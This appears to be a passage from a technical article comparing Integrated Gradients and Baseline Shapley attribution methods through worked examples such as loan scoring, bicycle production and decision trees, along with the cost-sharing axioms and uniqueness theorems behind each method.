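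Integrated Gradients splits the rise and the fall of the joint effect differently between the two features. As the joint effect rises to 0.071, income gets 0.046 of it and credit history gets 0.025. As it falls, income loses 0.005 and credit history loses 0.066, which leaves income with a net gain of 0.041 and credit history with a net loss of 0.041. In the last third of the line, credit history adds much less than it would have added with income still at its baseline, where it would be crossing the steep part of the curve. Income adds nearly as much as it would have added alone. The box with a baseline of (-3, 0) had the same kind of disagreement, with two terms that canceled in the total but not in the shares.

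The two methods can also nearly agree when the joint effect is large. Suppose the log-odds rise from -3 to 0, with one feature contributing 1 and the other 2. The probability rises by 0.453, and the joint effect is 0.159, more than a third of the change. Integrated Gradients gives the features 0.151 and 0.302, and Baseline Shapley gives them 0.151 and 0.301.

The reason is that this part of the curve is close to a parabola. The square of a sum, (x1 + x2)^2, consists of x1^2, x2^2 and the product 2 x1 x2, and both methods divide these terms in the same way. They first disagree at the cube, which includes the terms 3 x1^2 x2 and 3 x1 x2^2. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the cube at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46. Between log-odds of -2 and 2, the logistic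 curve bends first upwards and then downwards, which no parabola does. The size of a joint effect is therefore a poor guide to how much the two methods will disagree.

### Should shares be proportional to contributions?

Sundararajan and Najmi's proportionality rule applies when a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. It requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value. In their paper on characterizing Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace the rule to cost sharing. When several people invest in a fund whose return depends only on the total invested, it seems fair to pay each in proportion to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the rule makes less sense when people contribute different kinds of things, and that at first glance it suits cost sharing better than machine learning.

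Integrated Gradients gave the same result whether the base of the box was recorded as one length or two. Because it divides the effect of a weighted sum in proportion to each feature's contribution, splitting one feature in the sum doesn't change the other features' shares either. If the bank splits credit history into three features that contribute 1 each, both methods give each of the four features 0.190. Income already had 0.190 under Integrated Gradients, but its share under Baseline Shapley rises from 0.150, even though the applicant and her predicted probability haven't changed.

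Proportionality is also a much stronger requirement than it seems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies it along with completeness, linearity and two other conditions. One is that shares don't depend on a feature's unit or zero point. The other is that no share is negative when the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. A rule about sums can determine the shares for other functions because one can build many other functions out of sums. The volume of the box, for example, is

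x1^2 x2 = [ (x1 + x2)^3 - (x1 - x2)^3 - 2 x2^3 ] / 6.

For a side of 3 and a height of 2, the first cube is 125, and proportionality gives the side three fifths of it, or 75. The second cube is 1, with contributions of 3 and -2, so the side's share is 3. The third term doesn't involve the side. The side's share of the volume is therefore (75 - 3) / 6 = 12, the same share the exponent rule gave.

The shares are harder to defend when the contributions have opposite signs, because the comparison with investors no longer applies. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and the two contributions are 10 and -10. The probability is 0.5 at both ends. We can't divide by C, which is zero, but each share is still the contribution times the average slope. The contributions cancel at every point on the line, so the log-odds stay at 0, where the slope is 0.25. Integrated Gradients therefore gives shares of 2.5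 and -2.5, even though a probability can't change by more than 1. Baseline Shapley gives almost exactly 0.5 and -0.5. Its shares are averages of differences between the model's outputs, so they can't exceed the range of those outputs.

The bank can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability. On that scale the model is a plain sum, and both methods assign 1 to income and 3 to credit history. For a single logistic regression, Integrated Gradients on the probability scale only multiplies these contributions by a constant. Baseline Shapley on the probability scale also reflects that credit history alone would have raised the applicant's probability to 0.731, and income alone only to 0.269.

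### A cut-off

A rectifier has a corner instead of a smooth bend. Suppose two salespeople share a bonus of max(0, x1 + x2 - 1), the amount by which their combined sales exceed a target of 1. The first sells 1 and the second sells 0.5, so the bonus is 0.5. The baseline is no sales.

Neither of them would have earned a bonus alone, so the entire 0.5 is a joint effect. Baseline Shapley gives each of them 0.25. Integrated Gradients gives them 0.333 and 0.167, in proportion to their sales. The bonus stays at zero along the first two thirds of the line because combined sales are still below the target. In the last third, the first person's sales grow by 0.333 and the second's by 0.167, and each extra unit of sales adds one unit of bonus.

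The rectifier's slope is undefined exactly at the target, but the line passes through that point only once, and a single point doesn't affect an integral.

### The smaller of two features

A workshop with x1 frames and x2 pairs of wheels can build min(x1, x2) bicycles. With 1 frame and 3 pairs of wheels, it can build one. Removing either the frame or the wheels would leave it with none, so Baseline Shapley gives 0.5 to each. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from zero to the input, and pairs of wheels outnumber frames at every point after the start. It gives 1 to the frame and 0 to the wheels because a small increase in wheels along that line never increases the output.

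The minimum can be written using the rectifier, as min(x1, x2) = x1 - max(0, x1 - x2). With 1 frame and 3 pairs of wheels, x1 - x2 goes from 0 to -2, so the rectifier stays at zero and the minimum equals x1.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on this example and conclude that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. Giving wheels no credit would help someone decide what to buy next, because it shows that frames are the bottleneck, but it would seem strange to someone asking which parts the bicycle depended on.

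The Integrated Gradients answer looks less natural after a small change in the numbers. With 2 frames and 3 pairs of wheels, the frames get credit for both bicycles. With 4 frames and 3 pairs of wheels, the workshop can build three bicycles, but wheels now limit production, so the frames get no credit. Adding frames reduces their share from 2 to 0, even though extra frames never reduce the number of bicycles. Under Baseline Shapley, the same change raises their share from 1 to 1.5.

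Integrated Gradients here breaks a rule that Sundararajan and Najmi call demand monotonicity. Under this rule, if the output never falls as a feature increases, then increasing that feature must not reduce its share. They show that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies this rule together with linearity, symmetry, the unused-feature rule and independence from units. Proportionality helps to single out Integrated Gradients in the same way.

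### When the two features tie

With 3 frames and 3 pairs of wheels, the two quantities are equal at every point on the line from the baseline. At any of these points, adding frames alone has no effect on the number of bicycles, but removing frames reduces it one for one. The slope with respect to frames is therefore 0 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the partial derivative doesn't exist, and the same is true for wheels. The salespeople's line crosses the corner only once, but this line stays on it throughout, so there is nothing to integrate and Integrated Gradients is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the same example with a maximum instead of a minimum.

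Software will usually return an answer anyway, because it commonly sets the slope of a rectifier at zero to 0. If a network calculates the minimum as x1 - max(0, x1 - x2), the frames get all 3 bicycles. If it uses the equivalent formula x2 - max(0, x2 - x1), the wheels get all 3. This violates a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires the shares to be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input.

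One solution is to replace the rectifier with softplus, a smooth approximation of it. Softplus has a slope of exactly one half at zero, so each feature gets 1.5 however close the approximation is. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that for networks with rectifiers, the shares under such approximations approach the Integrated Gradients shares as the approximation improves. Their proof requires that the line meet corners only on a set of zero length, such as isolated points, and a tie violates this condition. Softplus therefore supplies a value for the tie, the equal split, where the original definition has none.

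### Networks fitted to data

Networks contain many rectifiers, and the disagreements at individual units could either add up or cancel. Feng and colleagues studied this with simulated tabular data with a known true function. Each simulation had 10,000 cases. They drew the features independently and uniformly between -1 and 2, and added random noise with a variance of 0.25 to the output. They then fitted rectifier networks, choosing the settings by cross-validation, and compared the two methods at 100 random inputs. The baseline set every feature to 0.5, the midpoint of its range.

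The first true function was a sum of five separate terms:

max(0, x1) + x2^3 + e^(-2 x3) + 1 / (1 + |x4|) + √|x5|.

This function has no joint effects, but a fitted network can still contain small ones because its units combine several features. Feng and colleagues found differences of similar size for the first three features, smaller ones for the fifth and much smaller ones for the fourth. They judged none of these differences substantial.

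Their second function had eight features and several joint effects:

x1 + ... + x8 + x1 x2 + 0.5 x3 x4^2 + 2 max(x5, x6) + 1.5 |x7 + x8|.

For the true function, the methods agree on x1 and x2, which appear only in a plain product and as separate terms. Any difference for x1 in the fitted network therefore comes from the fitting. In that network, the methods differed more for the other features, but not much more than for the true function. Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and that users can choose whichever method is more convenient. They recommend Baseline Shapley as the more general method because it also works for decision trees.

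The evidence supports only a modest version of this conclusion. The histograms show the differences between the methods, but not how large they are relative to the shares or how often the most important feature changes. The choice of functions also affects how much the methods can differ. For the true function, the term with x4^2 can make them differ by at most 0.28, and they agree exactly on the last term for about 64 percent of inputs. They also agree on the maximum whenever x5 and x6 lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, which happens half the time.

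When x5 and x6 lie on the same side, the disagreement can be large. At x5 = 2 and x6 = 1.5, the maximum term rises by 3 from the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x5, while Baseline Shapley gives 2 to x5 and 1 to x6. Feng and colleagues note that the two methods can give quite different values for a maximum, and that maxima arise naturally in rectifier networks. A histogram can show mostly small differences and still include a few cases like this one, and one of them may be the loan decision that a person wants explained.

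### When the order of the features is the same

Many users care more about which feature comes first than about the exact shares. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove that for logistic regression, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients always rank the features in the same order, from the largest positive share to the most negative.

For Baseline Shapley, the proof compares adding either of two features to a group that contains neither. Adding the feature with the larger contribution gives a larger sum and, since h always increases, a higher output. This holds for every group, so it holds for the average. For Integrated Gradients, the slopes at any given point on the line are the weights all multiplied by the same positive number, so the features rank by contribution at every point. In the bank's example, both methods put credit history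 ahead of income. This order also gets the best possible score on insertion tests, which change features in ranked order and measure how quickly the output rises.

The result covers any strictly increasing h with a positive slope, including the exponential curve in log-linear models. It doesn't cover an ordinary rectifier, which is flat below zero. With that rectifier, Baseline Shapley gives the two salespeople equal credit, while Integrated Gradients ranks one above the other. Hama and colleagues' proof for Baseline Shapley covers the leaky rectifier, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. If that number is 0.01, Baseline Shapley gives the salespeople 0.2575 and 0.2525, which restores the order.

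The two methods can order features differently if users rank them by the absolute size of their shares, as they often do to find the most important ones. Take an exponential curve with a baseline sum of 0 and contributions of 1, -1.1 and -1. Integrated Gradients gives shares of 0.606, -0.667 and -0.606, so the second feature ranks first. Baseline Shapley gives 0.844, -0.788 and -0.723, so the first feature ranks first. The order from most positive to most negative is the same under both methods.

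The proof for Integrated Gradients also requires a weighted sum, and a sum of curved terms isn't enough. Consider (1 + x1 + 0.9 x2^3)^2 as both features go from 0 to 1. The first feature adds 1 to the sum inside the brackets and the second adds 0.9. Baseline Shapley ranks them in that order, with shares of 3.90 and 3.51, but Integrated Gradients reverses the order, with shares of 3.45 and 3.96. This happens because the cubic term grows mostly near the end of the line, where the square is steepest.

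## The same feature recorded on a different scale

For the box with a side of 3 and a height of 2, Integrated Gradients gives 12 to the side and 6 to the height. If the model takes the area of the base as its feature instead of the side, the shares become 9 and 9, even though the box and its volume are the same. Baseline Shapley gives 9 and 9 either way.

Other scales move the Integrated Gradients shares further. Suppose the model's input for the side is u = x1^p for some positive p. The volume is then u^(2/p) x2, and by the exponent rule the side gets 2 / (2 + p) of the total. The side's share is 14.4 if the input is the square root of the side, and 6 if it is the fourth power. A suitable p can produce any share between 0 and 18.

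The scale matters to Integrated Gradients because it determines which path is straight. On the area scale, at point t along the path, the base area is 9t and the height is 2t, so the side is 3√t. A quarter of the way along, the side has reached half its final length, while the height has reached only a quarter of its final value. The side does more of its growing while the box is still low, when extra length adds little volume, so it gets less credit. The scale doesn't affect Baseline Shapley's split, because the method uses only the four hybrid inputs, which are the same boxes on any scale.

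Suppose two banks give every applicant the same score, but one bank's model takes income as its input and the other's takes the logarithm of income. Integrated Gradients can assign income different shares at the two banks. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to models that take the same inputs.

### Changes of unit and changes of scale

Changing a feature's unit replaces its value xi with c xi + d, where c isn't zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does this, and so does the common practice of subtracting a feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Affine scale invariance requires the shares to stay the same when we convert the explained input, the baseline and the model together.

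Both methods satisfy this rule. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is a rise from 50 to 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The distance grows from 20 to 36, but the output changes by only 5/9 as much per degree, so the product of distance and average slope is the same. The straight line from baseline to input also passes through the same temperatures at the same points. The shares can change, however, if the user forgets to convert the baseline. A baseline left at zero means 0 degrees Celsius before the switch to Fahrenheit and about -18 degrees Celsius after it.

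*Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) proposed ordinality, a much stronger rule for dividing costs. It requires the shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing transformation of a feature's scale, including squares and logarithms. Baseline Shapley satisfies ordinality but Integrated Gradients doesn't, as the box shows.

Baseline Shapley is also unaffected by reversing a feature's scale. Americans usually measure a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon, while Europeans measure fuel used per unit of distance. Suppose a driver used to drive 120 miles in a car that does 20 miles per gallon, and now drives 240 miles in one that does 60. Her fuel use fell from 6 gallons to 4. If the model takes gallons per mile, fuel use is distance times gallons per mile, and both methods give 4 gallons to the longer distance and -6 to the more efficient car. If it takes miles per gallon, Baseline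 Shapley still gives 4 and -6, but Integrated Gradients gives 3.30 and -5.30.

Ordinality is most attractive when the scale is a convention, as it is here, because the explanation of a fuel bill should not depend on whether the driver uses an American or a European scale. It is less attractive when intermediate values matter, because Baseline Shapley achieves it by ignoring every value between the baseline and the explained input. This is also why the method gave no credit to a feature that moved from -3 to 3 when the model squared it.

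### A larger value with a smaller share

In the bicycle workshop example, Integrated Gradients broke demand monotonicity, the rule that if increasing a feature never reduces the output, it must not reduce that feature's share either. Integrated Gradients can also break the rule on a smooth function, whereas the number of bicycles has a corner where there are as many frames as pairs of wheels.

Two resistors with resistances x1 and x2, connected in parallel, have a combined resistance of x1 x2 / (x1 + x2). In this example, the baseline is zero resistance in both, where the combined resistance is also zero, and the second resistor is 1 ohm.

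| First resistor (x1) | Combined resistance | Integrated Gradients: share of x1 | Baseline Shapley: share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.375 |

As the first resistor increases, the combined resistance rises and so does the resistor's share under Baseline Shapley. Its share under Integrated Gradients falls.

The slope with respect to x1 is x2^2 / (x1 + x2)^2. It depends only on the ratio of the two resistances, so it is constant along any straight line from zero. When x1 is 1, the slope is 1/4 and the share is 1 × 1/4 = 1/4. When x1 is 3, the first resistance is three times the second all along the line, so the slope is 1/16 and the share falls to 3 × 1/16 = 3/16. Increasing x1 further would reduce its share towards zero, and the second resistor would get nearly all the credit.

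Baseline Shapley can't behave this way. Feature i's share is an average of v(S with i) - v(S) over groups S. Increasing the feature can only raise the first term and doesn't affect the second.

In cost sharing, a method that breaks this rule lets a user lower her bill by ordering more. For features, the rule matters because people compare explanations. If two loan applicants differ only in their savings, the one with more savings could have a higher score but a smaller share for savings. A reader could easily conclude that her savings helped her less.

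### Two rules that no method can satisfy together

Integrated Gradients has its own advantage because it satisfies proportionality, the rule for functions that depend only on the sum of their features. Baseline Shapley violates that rule, as the example of the cube of a sum showed.

One might hope for a method that satisfies both proportionality and demand monotonicity. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1999, rule this out. They consider methods that are additive, so that the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares, and that charge nothing to users who don't affect the cost. They then add four further axioms: invariance to units, demand monotonicity, proportionality (which they call average cost pricing) and an upper limit on what users of the same good can pay. Only three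 pairs of these axioms are possible:

- Invariance to units and demand monotonicity lead to methods that average over orders, such as Baseline Shapley.
- Invariance to units and proportionality lead to the Aumann-Shapley method.
- Demand monotonicity and the upper limit lead to a third method, serial cost sharing.

The resistors illustrate part of this result. If Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies both invariance to units and proportionality, and it breaks demand monotonicity, then no method can have all three properties. Friedman and Moulin's theorem is stronger because it shows that demand monotonicity and proportionality conflict even without invariance to units.

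Proportionality also conflicts with ordinality, because whether a function depends only on the sum of its features depends on the scales used to record them. Suppose a firm's revenue is its sales volume times its price, both starting at 1. Volume doubles and price quadruples, so revenue rises from 1 to 8. If we instead record each feature as its number of doublings, volume goes from 0 to 1 and price from 0 to 2. Revenue is then 2 to the power of the sum of the two, so proportionality gives volume a third of the increase of 7, or 2.33.

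When volume and price are recorded directly, their increases are u = 1 and v = 3, and revenue rises by u + v + uv. The joint effect is uv = ((u + v)^2 - u^2 - v^2) / 2. Proportionality gives volume a quarter of (u + v)^2, which is 4, and all of u^2, which is 1, so volume gets (4 - 1) / 2 = 1.5 from the joint effect. Adding its main effect of 1 brings its share to 2.5. Ordinality requires volume's share to be the same on both scales, but proportionality requires 2.33 on the previous scale and 2.5 on this one.

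Integrated Gradients gives these two answers, while Baseline Shapley gives 2.5 on both scales. So choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, as Sarpong and Commey put it. They consider asking which of two methods is correct usually ill-posed. That is right for these two rules in general, although a particular application can still favour one. For example, a firm that reports growth in percentages rather than revenue in dollars has a reason to use doublings.

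### Mixing features instead of rescaling them

So far each feature has been rescaled on its own. When features are instead replaced with linear combinations of each other, Integrated Gradients is more consistent than Shapley values.

Suppose a lender's risk score is the cube of an applicant's total debt in thousands, and the baseline is no debt. An applicant who owes 5 thousand on a credit card and 1 thousand on an overdraft has a score of (5 + 1)³ = 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 to the card and 36 to the overdraft, which is 36 per thousand owed on each. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to the card and 46 to the overdraft, which is 34 per thousand owed on the card and 46 per thousand owed on the overdraft.

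The lender could instead record card debt and total debt. These contain the same information, but the score now depends only on the total. Both methods attribute all 216 to total debt, or 36 per thousand, and nothing to card debt.

Raising card debt while the total stays fixed means lowering the overdraft by the same amount, so the effect per thousand of card debt in the second record should equal the card's effect in the first record minus the overdraft's. For Integrated Gradients this difference is 36 - 36 = 0, which matches the second record. For Baseline Shapley it is 34 - 46 = -12, but the method gives 0 in the second record. Converting Baseline Shapley's results for the second record back to the two debts gives 36 per thousand for each, or 180 for the card and 36 for the overdraft. Its answer for the two debts therefore depends on how the lender recorded them.

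The same holds for any invertible linear mixing. Integrated Gradients effectively replaces the model with a linear function whose slopes are the model's average slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A linear mixing keeps that line straight, and the slopes change according to the chain rule, so the result is the same linear function written in different coordinates. Baseline Shapley instead evaluates the model at the corners of a box whose edges run along the features, so mixing the features changes the corners. In the lender's second record, one corner is a hybrid input with a card debt of 5 and a total of 0, which would require an overdraft of -5.

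Among methods that follow a single route from the baseline to the explained input, only the one that uses a straight line ensures, in every set of coordinates, that a feature with the same value at both ends gets no credit. If a route leaves the line, some combination of the features has the same value at both ends but changes along the way, so it can receive credit. If we recorded that combination as a feature, it would have the same value in the baseline and the explained input, so it should receive none.

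The argument is weak for features with separate meanings, such as income and age, which a bank has reason to distinguish rather than mix. It is stronger inside a neural network, where a layer outputs a list of numbers that the next layer combines linearly. One can often mix those numbers and adjust the next layer to compensate without changing any prediction, so the original coordinates may have no special status. They do have special status when a rectifier acts on each number separately, because mixing the numbers first would change the result.

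Baseline Shapley is consistent when each feature is rescaled separately, even nonlinearly, while Integrated Gradients is consistent under linear changes of coordinates, including those that mix features.

| Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes |
| Unused features get nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Interchangeable features with equal values get equal shares | Yes | Yes |
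| No negative shares if the output never falls between x' and x | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance to units | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinality | Yes | No |
| Demand monotonicity | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | No | Yes |
| Consistent effects per unit under linear mixing | No | Yes |

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) proves that Baseline Shapley satisfies the first six for networks built from analytic functions and rectifiers. Earlier work had shown the same for Integrated Gradients.

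### From costs to neural networks

A method can satisfy a set of axioms without being the only one that does. Most of the uniqueness results come from economics, where f is the cost of meeting users' demands and the baseline is no demand. Economists call Baseline Shapley with a baseline of zero the Shapley-Shubik method.

Friedman and Moulin's theorem for this method needs more than the two axioms above. As Sun and Sundararajan state it, a method must be a random order method if it satisfies additivity, demand monotonicity, invariance to units and a continuity condition near zero, and charges nothing to users who don't affect the cost. A random order method averages over orders, but it can weight them unequally and could even put the same user first every time. If users' names must also make no difference, every order gets equal weight, which gives Shapley-Shubik. Sprumont gave a different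 axiomatization of the method, based on ordinality.

According to Schut and colleagues, the cost-sharing results for Shapley-Shubik assume a cost function that is zero at the baseline, positive, continuously differentiable and never decreasing in any feature. A neural network can violate every one of these conditions.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried to close the gap by turning any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. They first change each feature's unit and zero point so that the baseline is zero and the explained input isn't negative. They then add a linear function steep enough that the total never falls as a feature increases. If the steepest downward slope anywhere is -5, adding 5 times each feature is enough. By linearity, the shares for the original model are the shares for the total minus the shares for the added function. Both functions can be treated as costs, so Sundararajan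 and Najmi apply the economists' theorems to them. They conclude that, apart from minor technical conditions, their uniqueness results for Baseline Shapley (based on demand monotonicity) and Integrated Gradients (based on proportionality) hold for all models with bounded slopes. Both results also need completeness, because a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy the other axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of the problem.

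But the economists' theorems restrict the methods as well as the functions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that cost shares can't be negative, whereas attributions can. So a method might satisfy linearity and invariance to units but still give a negative share for an increasing function, and the theorems wouldn't apply to it.

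A route that doubles back shows how this can happen. Take the product x1 x2 as both features go from 0 to 1. The route raises x2, raises x1, lowers x2 and lowers x1, returning to the start, then raises x2 and x1 again. The first feature gains 1 each time it rises, because x2 is then at 1. The second loses 1 when it falls with x1 at 1, and its rises add nothing because x1 is then at 0. The shares are 2 and -1, which add up to the correct total. The method is also linear and gives nothing to unused features, and it is independent of units if the same route is scaled in proportion to each box.

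Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that the mismatch invalidates Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients, along with the 2017 claim that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms. They repair both claims by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative when the output never falls on the way from x' to x. For continuously differentiable models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the unused-feature rule are exactly the averages over routes on which no feature reverses direction.

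The gap looks less serious for the demand monotonicity result. If a feature gets no share when it hasn't moved, and its share can't fall as the feature rises, then its share can't be negative for an increasing function. Demand monotonicity supplies much of what the proportionality result lacked, but it doesn't deal with kinks.

Some of the four characterizations of Integrated Gradients by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this repair. The proportionality version includes non-decreasing positivity as an axiom. Another, for single-route methods, relies on symmetry and invariance to units. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that symmetry alone isn't enough, because a route can keep two features together when their values are equal and follow a different path when they aren't. Invariance to units rules this out, because one can rescale any problem so that every feature goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then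 forces all the features to move together, which gives the straight line.

A third version uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares shares per unit of change. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between x' and x, its share per unit can't be greater. The rule applies even when the two features are in different models, and a feature that doesn't change must get nothing. In the lender's example, the card and the overdraft have equal slopes everywhere, so they must have equal shares per thousand. Baseline Shapley's 34 and 46 break the rule. For analytic models, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies it along with completeness, linearity and the unused-feature rule.

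These three versions extend to networks with rectifiers and maxima, on inputs where Integrated Gradients is defined. For symmetric monotonicity, the extension requires either non-decreasing positivity or restating the rule with small finite changes instead of slopes. The fourth version, which starts from how a method divides monomials, covers only analytic models.

Baseline Shapley has no comparable set of results for networks. Schut and colleagues note that Sundararajan and Najmi allowed for a baseline other than zero, but didn't address networks often not being increasing, positive or continuously differentiable. They leave extending the theorems based on demand monotonicity and ordinality to such networks for future work. Only uniqueness remains open, since Baseline Shapley's use of hybrid inputs ensures that it satisfies both rules for any model.

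## Decision rules with thresholds

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain level, and returns a fixed number for each set of answers. Lenders often use models that combine many trees. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*).

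Between thresholds, a tree's output doesn't change, so its slope with respect to every feature is zero. At a jump, no slope exists. Integrated Gradients accumulates slopes, so it gives every feature a share of zero even when the prediction has gone from rejection to approval. Evaluating more points on the line doesn't help, because the slope is zero at those points too. The salespeople's bonus also had no slope at one point, but its output didn't jump there, so the integral still accounted for the full change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasts, accordingly offers Integrated Gradients as a less computationally intensive alternative to Shapley values only when the forecasting system is differentiable.

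### The last threshold gets the credit

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if income x1 is above 0.5 and savings x2 are above 0.2, and otherwise outputs 0. We scale both features so that the baseline applicant is at 0 and the applicant whose approval we want to explain is at 1.

One fix is to follow the straight line and credit each jump to the feature that crosses its threshold there. At t = 0.2, savings cross their threshold, but the output stays at 0 because income is still too low. At t = 0.5, income crosses its threshold and the output jumps to 1, so income gets 1 and savings get 0. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5 because neither is enough alone, which makes the entire change a joint effect.

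If the lender lowers the income threshold to 0.1, savings cross their threshold last, so counting jumps gives 1 to savings and 0 to income. Baseline Shapley still gives 0.5 to each, because the outputs at the four hybrid inputs are the same for any two thresholds between 0 and 1.

If the lender instead approves anyone who meets either condition, the output jumps when the path crosses the first threshold. With the original thresholds, Integrated Gradients would give savings all the credit, while Baseline Shapley would again give 0.5 to each feature.

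Counting jumps can also reverse the explanation after a small change in the applicant. Under the original rule, suppose her income is 1 and her savings are 0.41. Savings cross their threshold 49 percent of the way along the line, just before income does, so income gets all the credit. If her savings are 0.39, they cross at 51 percent, after income, and get all the credit instead. Raising her savings from 0.39 to 0.41 therefore reduces their share from 1 to 0, which violates demand monotonicity.

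Baseline Shapley gives both applicants the same explanation. Filom and colleagues prove a more general result for trees when absent features take values drawn from the data. The thresholds divide the possible inputs into rectangular cells, and the Shapley shares are constant within each cell. Averaging over many baselines softens the reversals that come from counting jumps, because the reversals occur at different places for different baselines.

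### Models that mix smooth parts and jumps

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) developed jump counting into a general method. The paper treats a jump as a steep ramp, whose slope Integrated Gradients can accumulate. If the jump comes from a threshold on one feature, the ramp depends only on that feature, so that feature gets all the credit for the jump, however steep the ramp becomes.

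If the line crosses two thresholds at the same point, the shares depend on the shape of the ramp. In that case, Generalized Integrated Gradients applies the Shapley formula to the model's outputs in the cells that meet at that point. If both of the lender's thresholds were 0.5, for example, income and savings would get 0.5 each. Merrill and colleagues typically found no more than a few such ties per thousand crossings. But ties are usual for yes-or-no features if the trees put all their thresholds halfway between 0 and 1, and the method then gives the same shares as Baseline Shapley.

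The method also handles combinations of trees and smooth models. For example, a lender might combine a tree ensemble with a neural network, then use a curve to convert the combined score into a rank among all applicants. Integrated Gradients can't explain the tree part, and separate explanations of the two parts can't just be added together once the curve is applied.

In a small example, a tree outputs 1 if x1 is above 0.2 and 0 otherwise, a smooth model outputs x2, and the final score is the square of the sum of the two outputs. As both features go from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 4.

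| Part of the line | Change in score | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0 to 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| At the jump | 0.04 to 1.44 | 1.40 | 0 |
| After the jump | 1.44 to 4 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Total | 0 to 4 | 1.40 | 2.60 |

Baseline Shapley gives 2 to each feature. With the threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.2, Generalized Integrated Gradients would give 2.60 to x1 and 1.40 to x2.

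Merrill and colleagues claim that their method is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms. One of these axioms, insensitivity to remote change, allows the shares to depend only on how the model behaves close to the straight-line path. This excludes Baseline Shapley, since most hybrid inputs are far from that path. The theorem therefore can't help someone decide whether hybrid inputs should count. It also covers only thresholds on individual features, not a rule such as "income plus savings must exceed 1".

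They also object that Shapley values are arbitrary, because someone has to decide what the model outputs when a feature is absent. That is true of Shapley values in general, but with Baseline Shapley the user only has to choose a baseline, which Generalized Integrated Gradients also needs.

Their experiments mostly show that the method works as intended. In one, they added a third feature to a two-feature classification task and trained a tree ensemble on 14,000 cases. The added feature got no credit when it was pure noise, some when they mixed noise with the correct answer, and all the credit when it was the correct answer. Baseline Shapley would probably pass this test too. In another, they used the method to explain combinations of trees and a neural network trained on forest data. When they converted the neural network's scores into ranks, the vertical distance to water rose from ninth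 to fifth in importance, but there was no known correct ranking to compare this with.

### Shapley values for trees

Baseline Shapley doesn't need slopes, but evaluating all 2^n hybrid inputs is impractical for a model with hundreds of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of trees to compute exact Shapley values much faster. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that the version that replaces absent features with baseline values is correct.

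The proof treats each leaf (end point) of the tree as a separate rule that outputs the leaf's value if an input meets every condition on the path to the leaf, and 0 otherwise. The tree is the sum of these rules, so by linearity a feature's share for the tree is the sum of its shares for the rules.

If the explained input and the baseline both fail some condition, no hybrid input can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing. The same holds if one feature would have to take its value from both inputs at once. Otherwise, reaching the leaf requires a features from the explained input and b features from the baseline, while the remaining features make no difference. If the leaf's value is v, then

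- each of the a features gets v × (a - 1)! b! / (a + b)!
- each of the b features gets -v × a! (b - 1)! / (a + b)!

The second share is negative because switching one of these features away from its baseline value makes the leaf unreachable.

Suppose the lender's tree outputs 0.4 instead of 0 for applicants with enough income but too little savings. The approval leaf requires both features from the explained input, so a = 2 and b = 0, and each feature gets 0.5. The 0.4 leaf requires income from the explained input and savings from the baseline, so a = b = 1, and income gets 0.2 while savings get -0.2. The totals are 0.7 for income and 0.3 for savings.

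With this shortcut, the time needed for one baseline grows with the size of the tree rather than with 2^n. Using many baselines multiplies the work, but a tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold the input values fall. The algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) therefore counts how many baselines share each pattern of threshold results and processes each pattern once. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the computation required by such algorithms grows with the number of explained inputs plus the number of baselines, whereas the original implementation's grows with their product.

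Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a version that doesn't use baselines. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the fraction of training cases that took each one. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that this version is the most widely used because it is efficient, but that it can explain equivalent trees differently.

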